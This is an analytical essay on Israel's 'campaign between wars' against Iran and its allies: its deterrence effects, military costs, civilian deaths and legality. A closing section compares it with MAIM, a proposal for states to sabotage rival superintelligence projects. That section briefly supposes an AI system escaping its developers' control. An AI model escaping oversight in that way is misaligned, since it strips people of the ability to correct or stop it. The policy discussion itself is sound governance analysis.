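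The next exchange was more dangerous. In July 2024 a bomb in Tehran killed Ismail Haniyeh, the political leader of Hamas, and in September Israeli aircraft killed Nasrallah and a Revolutionary Guards general in Beirut. On 1 October Iran fired about 180 ballistic missiles at Israel, and debris killed a Palestinian man near Jericho. On 26 October Israel bombed air defences and missile factories in Iran, and the Iranian army reported four soldiers dead.

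In both exchanges, Iran had been retaliating for particular killings. On 13 June 2025, Israel bombed Iran's nuclear sites, missile forces and commanders, though Iran had not launched a new attack. The United States joined in nine days later. By the time the fighting stopped on 24 June, it had killed more than 1,000 people in Iran, according to the Iranian government, and about 30 in Israel.

The next war began on 28 February 2026, when joint American and Israeli strikes killed Iran's supreme leader, Ali Khamenei, and many senior officials and commanders. Iran fired about 700 ballistic missiles at Israel in the first 40 days, according to the Washington Examiner's *Lessons from the 40-day Iran war* (2026). About a tenth got past the defences, and 23 civilians died. Iran surely lost many more people than Israel did.

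By the usual definitions, Israel fought both of these wars for preventive reasons. Chuck Freilich, a former Israeli deputy national security adviser, writes that American critics of the 2026 war saw no imminent threat. He says Israelis answered that Iran was building deeper nuclear facilities and could soon have dug up its enriched uranium, and that nobody in Israel wanted to wait until it was too late to act. Israel had used the same reasoning for its campaign in Syria, but now applied it openly, on Iranian soil and at full scale.

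### Where the fighting stands in late 2026

The intense phase of the war ended in April 2026, but Israel and Iran attacked each other again in early June, stopping when President Trump stepped in (The Irish Times, *Israel and Iran end latest outbreak of fighting*, 2026). Two Israeli military sources told The New York Times that Netanyahu agreed to halt the strikes after a phone call with Trump (cited in Al-Monitor, *Live Updates*, 2026).

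On 17 June Trump signed an initial agreement to end the war. According to Naharnet's *US and Iran sign deal to end war* (2026), the agreement required Iran to dilute its highly enriched uranium, allowed it to sell its oil freely straight away, and gave the two governments 60 days to negotiate a final deal on the nuclear programme. They did not reach one. Al-Monitor's *Iran says contacts over ending war continue after talks finish with no* (2026) reports that days of Iranian talks with Qatari mediators ended without a breakthrough at the beginning of November. A few days later Trump confirmed new, limited strikes on Iranian air defences, according to Ynetnews' *US carries out fresh strikes on Iran* (2026).

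*Iran live updates* (Brennan, 2026) reported on 23 November that the talks had stalled and that the United States and Iran were still exchanging strikes, though far less intensely than in the spring. Two days earlier, an attack that Bahrain attributed to Iran had injured two people in Bahrain. Iran also claims control of the Strait of Hormuz, the outlet for much of the world's oil, and says it attacks ships that use routes it has not approved. Brent crude rose to $112 a barrel in October, according to CBS News' *Iran War Updates*.

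On 4 December Iran's top security official called the country's seven conditions for reopening the strait non-negotiable. By then the American blockade of Iranian ports had turned back at least 163 vessels. Andrews and Shawkat (2026) also report in *Live Updates* that Trump said it would "make sense" for Israel to resume its strikes on Iran once it had formed a new government.

### The quiet on the northern border

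Eisenkot and Siboni, writing for the Washington Institute in September 2019, called the campaign one of the main reasons for the long period of relative quiet in the north. They also thought it had greatly strengthened Israeli deterrence, and linked it to growth in the economy and tourism. But they admitted that the strikes could set off a full-scale war.

The dates don't fit Eisenkot and Siboni's claim very well. The quiet began in August 2006, when the war in Lebanon ended, and the first strike of the campaign came in January 2013. They avoid this problem by dating the change in Israeli practice to 2006, but Israel was not regularly bombing convoys in Syria then. Something else must have kept the peace for those first six years, most likely the memory of the 2006 war. Hezbollah's deployment in Syria helped afterwards.

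A better argument that the campaign put off war is that it may have made Israel less likely to start one. If Hezbollah had acquired hundreds of accurate missiles by 2018, an Israeli government would have been under strong pressure to attack before it had thousands. By keeping the number small, the strikes probably weakened the case for a preventive war in Lebanon, whether or not they deterred Hezbollah.

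The IDF became less confident that the campaign would put off war, according to Preisler-Swery, a researcher at its Dado Center. Writing in the Dado Center Journal's 2024 special issue, *"Swords of Iron" War* (Israel's name for the war that began in October 2023), Preisler-Swery says that as the campaign grew, officers saw that a miscalculation could bring war closer. They came to treat delaying war as a desirable result instead of a goal, and put more emphasis on entering it in good condition. Preisler-Swery adds that, from the start, Israel could keep striking below the threshold of war only as long as its enemies believed they would lose more than Israel in a full-scale war.

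### What Israel's enemies concluded

By 2022 that belief was weakening. Shelah and Valensi collected comments on the campaign from newspapers and research centres close to Iran and its allies, which had followed it for years, mostly through what Israelis said and wrote about it. In 2016 the Lebanese newspaper al-Akhbar had already called the campaign a "new failed Israeli strategy". Many of these writers saw it as a compromise by a country that could no longer win wars. They pointed out that Israel hit selected weapons but avoided killing Hezbollah's men, and that it did not attack the most dangerous missiles in Lebanon.

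Before the war, Citrinowicz described a similar judgement in the Middle East Institute's *Has Israel's campaign between wars reached impasse*. Israel had not attacked the tankers that carried Iranian oil to Lebanon, and senior Hezbollah officials concluded that Israel was unwilling or unable to endure the consequences of a war.

Some on that side did not think Israel was timid. A study from the al-Ittihad Center for Research and Development argued that Israel wanted a security zone reaching 40 to 80 kilometres into southern Syria, and perhaps the overthrow of the Syrian state. Its readers would not have taken the limited strikes as a sign of limited aims.

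Such articles are weak evidence of what leaders privately believed, because their writers had every reason to reassure supporters who were watching Israel bomb Syria month after month. Hezbollah's conduct is better evidence. In October 2022 Israel and Lebanon signed an agreement on their maritime border after Hezbollah had threatened war over an offshore gas field, and commentators in the axis credited the agreement to the threat. In March 2023 a man crossed from Lebanon and set off a bomb at Megiddo, well inside northern Israel. The next month militants linked to Hamas fired 34 rockets from Lebanon, which they could hardly have done without Hezbollah's knowledge. Israel's response was so restrained that Nasrallah joked it had bombed a banana orchard. Hezbollah also put up a tent on Israeli-held land at Mount Dov and kept it there for months.

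Israel had held back to prevent a war, but its restraint probably made Hezbollah more willing to take risks. On 8 October 2023, the day after the attack from Gaza, Hezbollah opened fire across the border but kept the fighting limited, and it seems to have expected Israel to do the same. Israel limited its response for almost a year, then launched the all-out war that Hezbollah's leaders apparently no longer thought it would risk.

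Shelah and Valensi also argue that the campaign turned Iran against Israel more directly. They rely mainly on Major General Aharon Haliva, then the head of Military Intelligence, who told an INSS conference in November 2022 that Israel had moved itself "from the back rows to the front row of the friction with Iran", and that Iranians now regarded it as perhaps their greatest enemy. He had little reason to exaggerate the harm done by operations that his own service had planned. But he blamed measures that went beyond the campaign, namely attacks on Iranian soil and on Iranians in various countries. His remark is therefore stronger evidence against the later expansion to Iran than against bombing convoys in Syria. He may also have understated the earlier friction between the two countries, since Iran had been arming Hezbollah since the 1980s.

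Shelah and Valensi also claim that the campaign helped unite Iran's allies, but the evidence for this is weaker. They describe a "counter-campaign between wars" in which the members of the axis joined forces to wear Israel down on several fronts. The attacks on American bases, the attack at Megiddo and the rockets of April 2023 fit this description. But these groups had already fought side by side for years to save Assad, and Shelah and Valensi accept that the American withdrawal from the region and Iran's reconciliation with Saudi Arabia also strengthened the axis. The campaign gave the allies a shared grievance but was probably not the main thing that held them together.

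Critics of the campaign blame Israel both for provoking its enemies and for holding back. Both criticisms can be right, because Israel struck often in Syria, where it expected little retaliation, and seldom in Lebanon, where it expected a lot. The strikes gave its enemies a growing list of attacks to avenge, and the restraint in Lebanon showed them that Israel feared retaliation from there.

### The attack from Gaza

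On 7 October 2023 Hamas killed about 1,200 people in Israel and took 251 hostages. The war that followed in Gaza lasted two years. By May 2024 it had killed more than 34,000 Palestinians, according to The Christian Science Monitor.

The campaign can hardly have provoked this attack, because the IDF rarely waged it in Gaza, which, like Lebanon, was an immunity area. Preisler-Swery writes that any operations there in recent years were limited and clandestine, and that a special forces mission in Khan Yunis had gone wrong in November 2018. Israel fought several short rounds in Gaza after 2014, mostly against a smaller group, Palestinian Islamic Jihad. It came to believe that Hamas was deterred and to prefer it as the territory's ruler.

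Preisler-Swery nevertheless considers the attack the low point of the campaign's failure to deter. She argues that the campaign was meant to strengthen Israel's deterrence in general, and that the immunity areas should have warned Israel that this deterrence was eroding. This is a fair objection to the doctrine, whose stated aim was to maintain deterrence, with no caveat that it would work only where Israel bombed. It is less convincing as a criticism of the strikes themselves. Israel was in fact afraid to do in Gaza what it was doing in Syria, and Hamas could see this even after watching ten years of strikes on Syria.

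Her own account of Hamas's likely motives also suggests causes other than the campaign. She lists the prospect of normal relations between Israel and Saudi Arabia, the chance of opening other fronts with Iranian backing, and Israel's internal political conflict. She adds that Hamas's leaders acted on religious faith as well as on what they expected to gain or lose. The strikes in Syria could have affected only one of these motives, the hope that allies would join in. Shelah and Valensi had warned of such a war on several fronts.

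Hamas was largely disappointed. Hezbollah joined in with limited fire, Iraqi and Yemeni groups launched missiles and drones, and Iran stayed out until the strike on its consulate six months later. The axis had learned to coordinate, but its members were still unwilling to risk everything for one another. Preisler-Swery also points out that the war did not begin in the north, where Hezbollah had elite troops on the border and one of the region's largest missile arsenals. Deterrence there was eroding but had not collapsed. The campaign may be part of the reason, along with the destruction both sides expected from a war in Lebanon.

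### A failure that taught useful skills

Schanzer, of the Foundation for Defense of Democracies, was among the analysts who admired the campaign before 2023. Nearly a year into the war, he asked current and former Israeli officials what they thought of the campaign. Some said it had failed at its main purpose, which was to forestall a major war. Others said the war would have been far worse if Israel had not weakened its enemies first. Schanzer found it hard to argue with either group.

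A former Air Force official told Schanzer that some of the IDF's most impressive operations had borrowed the campaign's methods. Israel had spent ten years learning to quickly find a target, pass the intelligence to a pilot and strike. It used the same methods to kill Nasrallah in September 2024 and to bomb Iran in June 2025. He concluded that the campaign "may have been the most successful military failure in modern history".

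The claim about skills is believable, because the Air Force and Military Intelligence planned and flew the campaign and then fought these wars. How much the campaign added to those skills is less clear. The sabotage of Hezbollah's pagers and radios in September 2024, which did much to break its command, took years of separate preparation. A well-funded air force would also have trained for wartime missions without bombing Syria every month. Most of the army gained no such practice, and some officers believe the campaign left it less prepared for war.

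Schanzer also partly blames the campaign for the October 2023 attack. Israel had decided not to use the campaign to wear down Hamas, which it considered the lesser threat, and so "one could argue" that the campaign made the attack possible. But Israel could have decided differently about Hamas while still bombing Syria, and it would have feared rocket fire from Gaza even without the campaign.

Better skills may even shorten the time between wars, because a government that expects to win has less reason to wait. One former senior official told Schanzer in 2025 that the goal was still to prevent the next war "until we want to launch one on Israel's terms". Eisenkot's doctrine also included preparing to win, but this official described a delay that would end when Israel chose. About half a year later Israel was at war with Iran again, though not entirely on its own terms. According to Freilich,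 Trump was pushing for the attack while Netanyahu asked for a postponement because neither country was ready. Freilich expected the war to be a military success but a strategic failure.

### Which wars would have happened anyway?

The campaign played a different part in each war. Hamas would almost certainly have attacked in October 2023 even if Israel had never bombed a convoy in Syria. Hezbollah might well have joined in too, since it presented its fire as support for Gaza. Without the campaign, Hezbollah might have had many more precision missiles, and perhaps more respect for Israel's willingness to fight. The first would have made war more likely and the second less likely, and nobody can say which would have mattered more.

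Iran's barrage of April 2024 is the clearest consequence of Israel's methods. Iran launched it in response to a single strike, as it said at the time, and Israel had carried out many strikes of that kind before. The war in Gaza also contributed, because it had made Israel bolder in Syria and had put Iran's leaders under pressure from hardliners who complained that they were too passive. Iran might have responded less forcefully to the same strike in 2021.

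The campaign's links to the wars of 2025 and 2026 are less direct. Israel learned from its two exchanges with Iran in 2024 that it could bomb Iran and withstand the retaliation, and the second exchange damaged air defences that would have protected Iran the next time. A strike like those in the campaign therefore helped make full-scale war possible. But Israel had considered bombing Iran's nuclear sites since at least 2012. Hezbollah's defeat and Trump's return to office also removed obstacles to war that were unrelated to the strikes in Syria.

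Israelis who credit the campaign with postponing war and those who say it brought war closer both have to guess what Hezbollah or Israel would have done without it, because there was no similar border where Israel held its fire. If Israel's alternative was an earlier open war, the 12-day war with Iran in June 2025 offers a rough comparison. Another war began eight months later. In between, Iran replaced its missiles so quickly that it surprised both Israel and the United States, according to Yaakov Katz, an Israeli author interviewed by the Washington Examiner.

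## What did the campaign cost Israel and others?

Israel's strikes may have delayed a war in the north, but they used up munitions, took up commanders' attention and limited Israel's freedom to take sides over Ukraine. They also killed Syrian civilians, though far fewer than most other foreign air campaigns in Syria did. The strikes probably broke international law, which had few consequences for Israel at the time but weakened a rule that protects weaker states.

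### Readiness for a large war

The campaign used up weapons that Israel would need in a bigger war. As its enemies tried harder to intercept Israeli missiles, the Air Force fired more of the expensive long-range munitions that keep its crews out of danger. Shelah and Valensi call this a "munitions attrition race". They report that senior officials saw it as a significant factor in the IDF's "anorexia", a shortage of wartime armaments.

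The public figures are inexact, but they suggest a modest drain on Israel's munitions. The 5,500 munitions that the Air Force used in the campaign during Norkin's five years as commander equal about 4 percent of the bombs it dropped in the wars after October 2023. But such totals count a long-range missile the same as an ordinary guided bomb, so the campaign may have used a much larger share of the scarcest weapons.

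Intelligence was also scarce. In the Dado Center Journal, Preisler-Swery writes that using intelligence sources for the campaign distorted the IDF's picture of the enemy. She doesn't explain how, but an analyst who spends the week looking for the next convoy probably learns less about how Hezbollah would fight a war.

The skills officers learned in the campaign were also hard to transfer to a large war. Before a strike in Syria, a small group of Air Force and intelligence officers could prepare for a long time, with nearly complete knowledge of one target, and expect to lose nobody. In a large war, officers have to hit thousands of targets with patchy information while the enemy fires back. Commanders had also got used to controlling each operation from the top and managing its risks in detail. That works for one raid, but a general staff cannot supervise every battalion in a ground war.

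The IDF had already made a similar mistake. During the Palestinian uprising of 2000 to 2005, commanders dismissed questions about when armoured troops had last trained in their tanks, because they thought coming under fire in the West Bank prepared them better than any exercise. The 2006 war in Lebanon proved them wrong. Near the end of that war, Hezbollah brought down a helicopter that was airlifting troops, and the IDF stopped the whole operation. Shelah and Valensi explain that the Air Force had not faced an enemy air force for decades and had grown used to operating without losses, so a single downed aircraft could influence decisions.

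The comparison with 2006 is inexact because policing the West Bank gave the ground forces bad habits, while the campaign mostly left them out. The campaign's critics inside the IDF argued that the army should not keep up such a high rate of strikes while it neglected the ground forces and put off reforming them. Kochavi's plan for 2019 to 2023 promised to rebuild them, but Preisler-Swery writes that the work was far from finished and that the strikes kept expanding. Fewer strikes might not have meant better ground forces, since Israeli leaders were reluctant to send troops to occupy territory anyway.

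The campaign did more direct harm on the northern border. The IDF made its troops there hold back, even when Hezbollah provoked them, to protect the intelligence sources on which the campaign relied and to preserve the limits it had established with Hezbollah. There was some logic to this, since a patrol that acts on a secret tip may reveal where the tip came from. But Preisler-Swery calls the restraint excessive, and it weakened Israel's ordinary border defence for the sake of strikes deep inside Syria.

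She also credits the campaign with teaching the IDF to combine air strikes with cyber operations, intelligence and diplomacy, and to do so in several countries at once. It also led the IDF to plan for a war against Iran and its allies together. These lessons were of little use on 7 October 2023, when Israel needed soldiers on the Gaza border, but they were useful in the fighting with Hezbollah and Iran from 2024 onwards, much of which Israel did from the air.

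### Ortal's fly and elephant

Ortal's more basic objection is that the campaign depended on the forces it was competing with for money. He tells a fable about a fly that rides on an elephant's back and says, "Look at all the dust we are kicking up." The fly is the campaign, and the elephant is the IDF's ability to win a war. An enemy lets a strike pass because it fears the consequences of escalating.

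Ortal's main evidence is the contrast between Syria, where Iran and Hezbollah had not yet built up a large rocket force, and the immunity areas of Lebanon and Gaza. Rockets also let the enemy decide when a fight would end. During the Gaza operations of 2008–2009 and 2012, Israel announced several pauses, and rocket fire ended every one. Israel could have removed the rockets only by capturing towns and holding them for a long time, and its enemies knew it didn't want to. He therefore wanted the IDF to invest in a faster way to destroy rocket forces. Otherwise, he expected Syria to become immune as well.

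Ortal was probably right that the freedom to strike depends on the ability to win. Outside open war, Israel began to bomb Lebanon regularly only after it had defeated Hezbollah in 2024. But that victory owed a great deal to the Air Force and Military Intelligence, the two branches that the campaign had exercised most, so it is less clear that the money spent on the strikes reduced Israel's ability to win that war.

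His own account of Syria also complicates the argument. He writes that Israel could have tipped the balance in the civil war. Assad therefore had reason to fear even a limited Israeli intervention, and Israel did not need to threaten him with full-scale war.

### Caution over Ukraine

The campaign's clearest diplomatic downside was Israel's evasive position on Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine. The government justified this position by the need to keep flying over Syria. Senior Israeli officials were among those who argued that Israel should take into account the risk of Russia shooting down an Israeli aircraft. Shelah and Valensi cite this as another example of how important the loss of a single plane had become.

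Israel kept its access to Syrian airspace, but Russia did not become friendlier. In her study for INSS, Kaduri found that the two militaries were still coordinating in early 2023. In 2022, however, an S-300 battery under Russian control had apparently fired at Israeli planes, and Russia had strongly condemned the strikes on Syrian airports at the United Nations. Iran was also selling weapons to Russia and could ask for limits on Israeli flights in return. Nobody knows whether Russia would have closed Syrian airspace to Israel if Israel had openly sided with Ukraine. Russia had little to gain from a clash with Israel while its army was fighting in Ukraine.

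The campaign may also have helped Israel diplomatically. Preisler-Swery credits its operations against Iran and the Islamic State with helping to improve relations with the Gulf states, and even with contributing to the Abraham Accords of 2020, in which the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain established relations with Israel. This is plausible because those governments also feared Iran. But they had other reasons to sign, including what the United States offered them, so the strikes probably played only a small part.

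### Civilian deaths in Syria

The most thorough count of civilian deaths is in *Why did they bomb us?* (2021) by Airwars, a London organisation that tracks civilian harm from air strikes. Its researchers searched local news and social media in Arabic, Hebrew and English, located each incident and graded the evidence. They found claims that Israeli strikes had killed between 53 and 97 civilians from January 2013 to October 2021. In many of these cases, some sources blamed somebody else. Excluding those cases, Airwars judged that Israel had probably killed between 14 and 40 civilians. It also counted at least 631 dead fighters.

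These numbers are low for almost nine years of bombing. By the same method, Airwars estimated that Israel killed between 151 and 192 civilians in Gaza in 11 days of May 2021. Airwars attributes the difference mainly to what Israel hit and where. Of the 185 strikes in Syria that it reviewed, 120 hit military targets such as ammunition warehouses, airfields and convoys, usually away from towns. Israel could also choose when to strike in Syria. Daniel Reisner, a former head of the IDF's law department, told Airwars that an air force responding to rocket fire from Gaza does not have "three weeks to prepare".

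The estimate could be wrong in either direction. Airwars began monitoring the strikes in real time only in 2019 and searched old reports for the earlier years. It found no claims of civilian harm in the first four years. That is good evidence that Israel killed few civilians then, but several air forces were bombing the country, so people could easily have missed a death near a remote depot or blamed it on someone else.

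Syrian missiles aimed at Israeli aircraft may have caused some of the other deaths. Some sources blamed them in five of the 22 incidents with civilian casualties, including one that killed four members of a family in Hama in January 2021. Sources also disagreed about the death of a woman at a roundabout during a raid on Damascus on 19 February 2023. The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights blamed Israeli missiles, while Airwars recorded that the missile might have been Syrian. Even if it was, the Syrians fired it because Israel was attacking, so her death still counts as a result of the campaign.

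The count of fighters is also doubtful. Airwars attributes between 253 and 334 of the deaths to 23 Israeli strikes in Deir ez-Zor, but according to Şaban, Israel did not attack that province. American aircraft were also flying there, and local people may have blamed Israel for some American strikes.

The Syrian Observatory for Human Rights, which relies on a network of sources inside Syria, gives even lower civilian tolls for later years. Its *Second attack in 2023* (2023) lists 32 Israeli attacks in 2022, which killed one civilian and 89 combatants. Kaduri, who worked from public reports, counted nearly the same number of attacks but about ten dead civilians and only some 30 dead combatants. The two evidently disagree about who died, and perhaps about who was a civilian. For 2023, the Observatory's *Highest annual death toll in three years* attributes four of Syria's 1,889 civilian deaths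 to Israel. First reports can also change quickly. After a strike near Aleppo at the end of 2023, the Observatory raised its toll from four fighters to eight people, three of them civilians, according to Arab News' *More than 4,360 dead in Syria war in 2023*.

All these sources put the number of civilians killed in the campaign's first ten years in the tens rather than the hundreds. The strikes also harmed civilians in other ways. In March 2019 a strike on a rocket workshop near Aleppo's airport blacked out the whole city. The four strikes that closed the airports of Damascus and Aleppo in 2022 disrupted civilian life deliberately, to put pressure on Assad.

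Some evidence suggests that the pressure worked. Assad asked Iran not to attack Israel from Syria, reportedly to stop Israeli strikes from disrupting reconstruction. But closing an airport also harmed many people who had no say over the weapons shipments. Kaduri recommended that Israel limit attacks on civilian targets such as airports when the attacks did not stop any weapons.

The deniability that let Assad avoid a war also left bereaved families with nobody to hold responsible. When Airwars asked about civilian harm in Syria, an IDF spokesperson answered that "the IDF does not respond to foreign reports". Israel had never admitted to killing a civilian there, while the American-led coalition, which bombed Syria far more heavily, had acknowledged several hundred deaths.

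### The ban on force

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter prohibits states from using force "against the territorial integrity or political independence of any state". A government may use force on another state's territory if that state consents or the Security Council authorises it. Otherwise it must rely on self-defence, which Article 51 permits "if an armed attack occurs". Syria did not consent to Israel's strikes and the Council did not authorise them, so their legality depends on whether they were self-defence.

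Many lawyers accept that a state need not wait to be attacked before using force in self-defence. The classic test comes from Daniel Webster, a nineteenth-century American secretary of state, who required a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means and no moment of deliberation". Nicholas Tsagourias explains in the Lieber Institute's *Israel's Actions in Syria and the Outer Limits of Self-Defence* (2025) that this covers preemptive force, used against an imminent attack, but not preventive force, used against a more distant danger. A UN panel made the same distinction in 2004. It reasoned that a state with good evidence of a more distant danger should take it to the Security Council, and that if the Council refused to act, there would by definition still be time for negotiation, deterrence and containment.

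A missile on its way to a Hezbollah warehouse is a distant danger in this sense. Lawyers who reject preventive self-defence mainly worry that almost any state could invoke it, since almost every state has a rival building up its forces. Cohen and Chachko (2018), in *The Israel-Iran-Syria Clash and the Law on Use of Force*, add that the doctrine favours powerful states, which can act on such fears, over weak ones. The Non-Aligned Movement, which includes most of the world's developing countries, has repeatedly denounced even anticipatory self-defence.

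*On Israeli Airstrikes in Syria*, by the retired American major general Charles Dunlap in Just Security, makes the best legal case for the strikes. Dunlap relies on a broader idea of imminence that the American and British governments had endorsed. It lets a state consider whether it will get another clear opportunity to defend itself. Once Hezbollah had hidden the missiles in Lebanese towns, Israel could destroy them only at great risk to civilians, so its last good chance might be to strike them in a warehouse in Damascus.

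Oona Hathaway replied in Just Security's *Recent Israeli Strikes on Syria and the Prohibition on the Unilateral Use of Force* that if "imminent" covers weapons that someone may move, store and perhaps use in a future attack, the word no longer limits anything. Her legal argument is stronger than Dunlap's. His argument is a good reason to strike early if a strike is lawful at all, but it doesn't show that Hezbollah was about to attack.

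Israel has rarely made a legal argument for the campaign. It did make one for its 1981 bombing of Iraq's reactor, telling the United Nations that the speed and power of nuclear weapons had changed what counts as an armed attack, but the Security Council unanimously condemned the raid. During the campaign, Israeli leaders said their policy was to keep advanced weapons from Hezbollah, but they did not say which legal rule permitted it. Cohen and Chachko inferred that the policy rested on preventive self-defence. They saw good reasons to reject that doctrine but sympathised with Israel's position, because a likely Russian veto blocked action in the Security Council and hardly anyone enforced the UN resolution that restricted Hezbollah in Lebanon.

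Other writers suggested that Israel needed no new justification for bombing Syria because their war had never formally ended. But Hathaway points out that the same argument would allow Syria to bomb Israel.

### What the silence left behind

Article 51 requires a state that acts in self-defence to report it to the Security Council. Hathaway noted in January 2018 that Israel had not reported its strikes in Syria. This silence let Israel avoid defending a weak case in public, but it also lost some credibility. Lawfare's *A Call for Article 51 Letters* explains that, as the International Court of Justice has held, failing to report can weaken a later claim of self-defence.

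Lawyers disagree about whether such strikes can change the law. Customary international law develops from what states do and their belief that the law allows it. Opinio Juris' *Why Al-Kibar Does Not Contribute to Pre-Emptive Self-Defence* (2018) argues that Israel's bombing of the Syrian reactor in 2007 set no precedent because Israel gave no legal justification, even when it admitted to the strike. The same reasoning applies to most of the campaign.

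Other governments were also fairly quiet. Arms Control Law's *Syria Update, and the Evolution of a Right of Counterproliferation-Oriented Preemptive Self-Defense?* (2013) contrasted the wide condemnation of Israel's attack in 1981 with the muted reactions to its attacks in 2007 and 2013, and suggested that states might be coming to accept them. Kevin Jon Heller objected in Opinio Juris' *Charlie Dunlap's Defence of Israel's Attacks on Hezbollah in Syria* (2017) that states could hardly accept a legal claim that Israel had never made. *Quantum of Silence* (Lewis, Modirzadeh and Blum, 2019) concludes that no amount of silence has a clear legal effect. Protesting is still safer for a weak state, which is why SNHR, a Syrian human rights group, urges the country's new government to keep objecting to Israeli operations.

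The campaign therefore probably set no formal precedent. Hathaway thought it damaged the ban on force anyway, because each strike that passes without a defence or a penalty makes the ban look less serious. Her worry seems better founded now than in 2018. Most international lawyers who commented on the American and Israeli attack on Iran in February 2026 considered it illegal, but Canada and Australia supported it within hours, and Germany's chancellor, Friedrich Merz, said it was "not the time to lecture our partners and allies". Just Security's *The International Community at a Crossroads Over Iran* (2026) attributes the mild response partly to Iran's conduct, including its massacre of thousands of protesters the month before. A state that attacked a less hated government might face stronger criticism.

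Even if no court agrees that Israel's strikes were lawful, a government that wants to bomb or sabotage a rival's weapons can point out that Israel carried out well over a hundred of them in ten years and faced almost no legal consequences. Israel's enemies can use the same reasoning to justify attacking Israeli weapons. Speaking about Israel's attacks on Syria's arsenal after Assad fell, Ben Saul, a UN human rights expert, warned that a right to disarm disliked countries would be "a recipe for global chaos".

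## What has been proposed against rival AI projects, and is it deterrence?

The best-known proposal to sabotage rival AI projects is Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM). Its supporters present it as deterrence, which is partly accurate, since a state would hold its most damaging attacks in reserve and a rival could avoid them by not bidding for dominance. But they also expect states to carry out smaller attacks as warnings, and they consider an attack useful even if it only slows a rival. In those respects MAIM looks more like Israel's campaign in Syria, which relied on the strikes themselves rather than the threat of them.

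### The argument for MAIM

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed MAIM in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American research organisation; Schmidt is a former head of Google; and Wang founded the data company Scale AI. They define superintelligence as AI vastly better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. A state that alone possessed it might develop new weapons much faster than anyone else and dominate its rivals completely. If that state lost control of the system instead, everyone would be in danger. A rival would therefore fear for its survival whether the project succeeded or failed, and they conclude that it would not wait for the outcome.

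How long a rival could wait before intervening depends on what Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems carry out AI research with full autonomy. Critics had pointed out that the United States and China are probably only months apart in AI. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a recursion could turn a lead of months into an insurmountable one. They also expect a recursion to take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave other states time to intervene.

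Hendrycks and colleagues list the possible responses in order of escalation. A worried state would start with espionage and move on to covert sabotage, which they compare to Stuxnet. If that failed, it could launch overt cyberattacks, then physically attack data centres, and in dire circumstances threaten targets unrelated to AI. They call attacks on AI projects "maiming attacks".

The ladder is supposed to give the target a chance to back down before the damage becomes severe. In *Refining MAIM*, published in April 2025 by the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), David Abecassis points out that the attacker also needs the ladder, because it has to try milder methods to learn whether harsher ones are necessary. If that is right, a state can't keep all of its sabotage in reserve.

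Most of the paper's other recommendations aim to make the threat stable. It says states should tell each other what steps they would take as they escalate, so that none mistakes a limited attack for the start of a war. They should develop cyberattacks good enough to make bombing unnecessary, and build large data centres far from cities. They should also distinguish destabilising projects from ordinary uses of AI, and work towards inspections. Hendrycks and Khoja add that states should avoid protecting their projects in ways that a rival could see as a drastic escalation. This means deliberately leaving some of a country's most valuable research exposed. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 set a precedent by limiting the defences that the United States and the Soviet Union could build against each other's missiles.

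In the paper's answers to likely questions, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang say they are not advocating attacks. They think states will want to sabotage threatening projects anyway, and that their recommendations would make this less dangerous. Delaney's *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* (ASI stands for artificial superintelligence) separates the prediction that states will behave this way from the judgement that it would be good if they did. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang make both claims. Their denial is fair as far as the prediction goes, but a government that followed their recommendations would have better cyberweapons and more exposed targets to use them on, so attacks would probably become easier.

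Before MAIM, Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI made a similar proposal in *Time* in 2023. He argued for an international moratorium on the most advanced AI development, whose members would be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by air strike. Under his plan, states would agree on a rule and use force against whoever broke it. Minimal versions of MAIM need no treaty, so each state would judge for itself when a rival had gone too far.

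### Threatened sabotage and actual sabotage

The MAIM paper is inconsistent about whether states would attack or only threaten to. In its abstract, a bid for dominance "is met with preventive sabotage by rivals". In its executive summary, states that want to survive "may threaten to sabotage" competing projects. In *On the Rationality of Deterring ASI*, a version of the summary posted on a forum, states "may preventively sabotage" them. Sabotage and the threat of sabotage are different policies, though the differences in wording may be accidents of editing.

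In *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, Barnett and Scher (2025) deliberately leave the question open. They describe four ways governments might respond to advanced AI. One of them, Threat of Sabotage, is a broader version of MAIM in which AI progress stalls without formal cooperation because each country expects others to interfere with a dangerous project. Countries might escalate to actual attacks, or the threat might be enough to make them police themselves.

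They think the scenario could be stable only if states can see and sabotage each other's progress, and can do both faster than a rival could secretly race ahead. They rate its risk of war as high and its risk of losing control of AI as medium. They would prefer countries to build the means to halt AI development by agreement, and they see Threat of Sabotage partly as something to move on from. They also ask whether repeated sabotage is viable, because each attack uses up a method and the target improves its defences. That question matters mainly if states carry out sabotage rather than only threaten it.

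Hendrycks and Khoja's use of "preemption" for MAIM is similarly loose. Most maiming attacks would respond to an imminent capability rather than an imminent attack, and nobody would know yet how the capability's owner meant to use it. That makes them preventive, like Israel's strikes on convoys. Burdette and Demelash's *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence* treats a war to deny AI to a rival as preventive war. One exception would be an attack on a system about to escape its developers' control, since the danger would be immediate whatever the rival government intended.

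### Three tests

A deterrent threat succeeds when nobody has to carry it out, and the target can avoid it by holding back. A campaign against capabilities succeeds by destroying or delaying them, over and over if necessary, whatever the target decides. Real policies often combine the two, so it helps to ask three questions of each:

| | A purely deterrent threat | Israel's campaign | MAIM |
|---|---|---|---|
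| Is there a stated line? | Yes | Yes for some weapons, less so as targets spread | One main example, with deliberate ambiguity |
| Does restraint end the attacks? | Restraint prevents them | Not reliably | In principle, if the rival can prove it |
| Does an attack mean that the policy failed? | Yes | No | Not necessarily |

These questions follow from the definition of deterrence, but neither the Israeli writers nor MAIM's supporters pose them in this form. A brief search found no published work that compares the campaign between the wars with MAIM. Hendrycks and Khoja come closest when they call MAIM "analogous to the ongoing US preemption of Iran's nuclear-development efforts", but don't develop the comparison. Barnett and Scher list the American and Israeli cyberattacks on Iran as a precedent, along with Allied sabotage of Nazi Germany's nuclear project and American cyber sabotage of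 North Korea's. Shapira, writing before MAIM existed, acknowledged that the Israeli campaign might offer no lessons for American competition with China and Russia.

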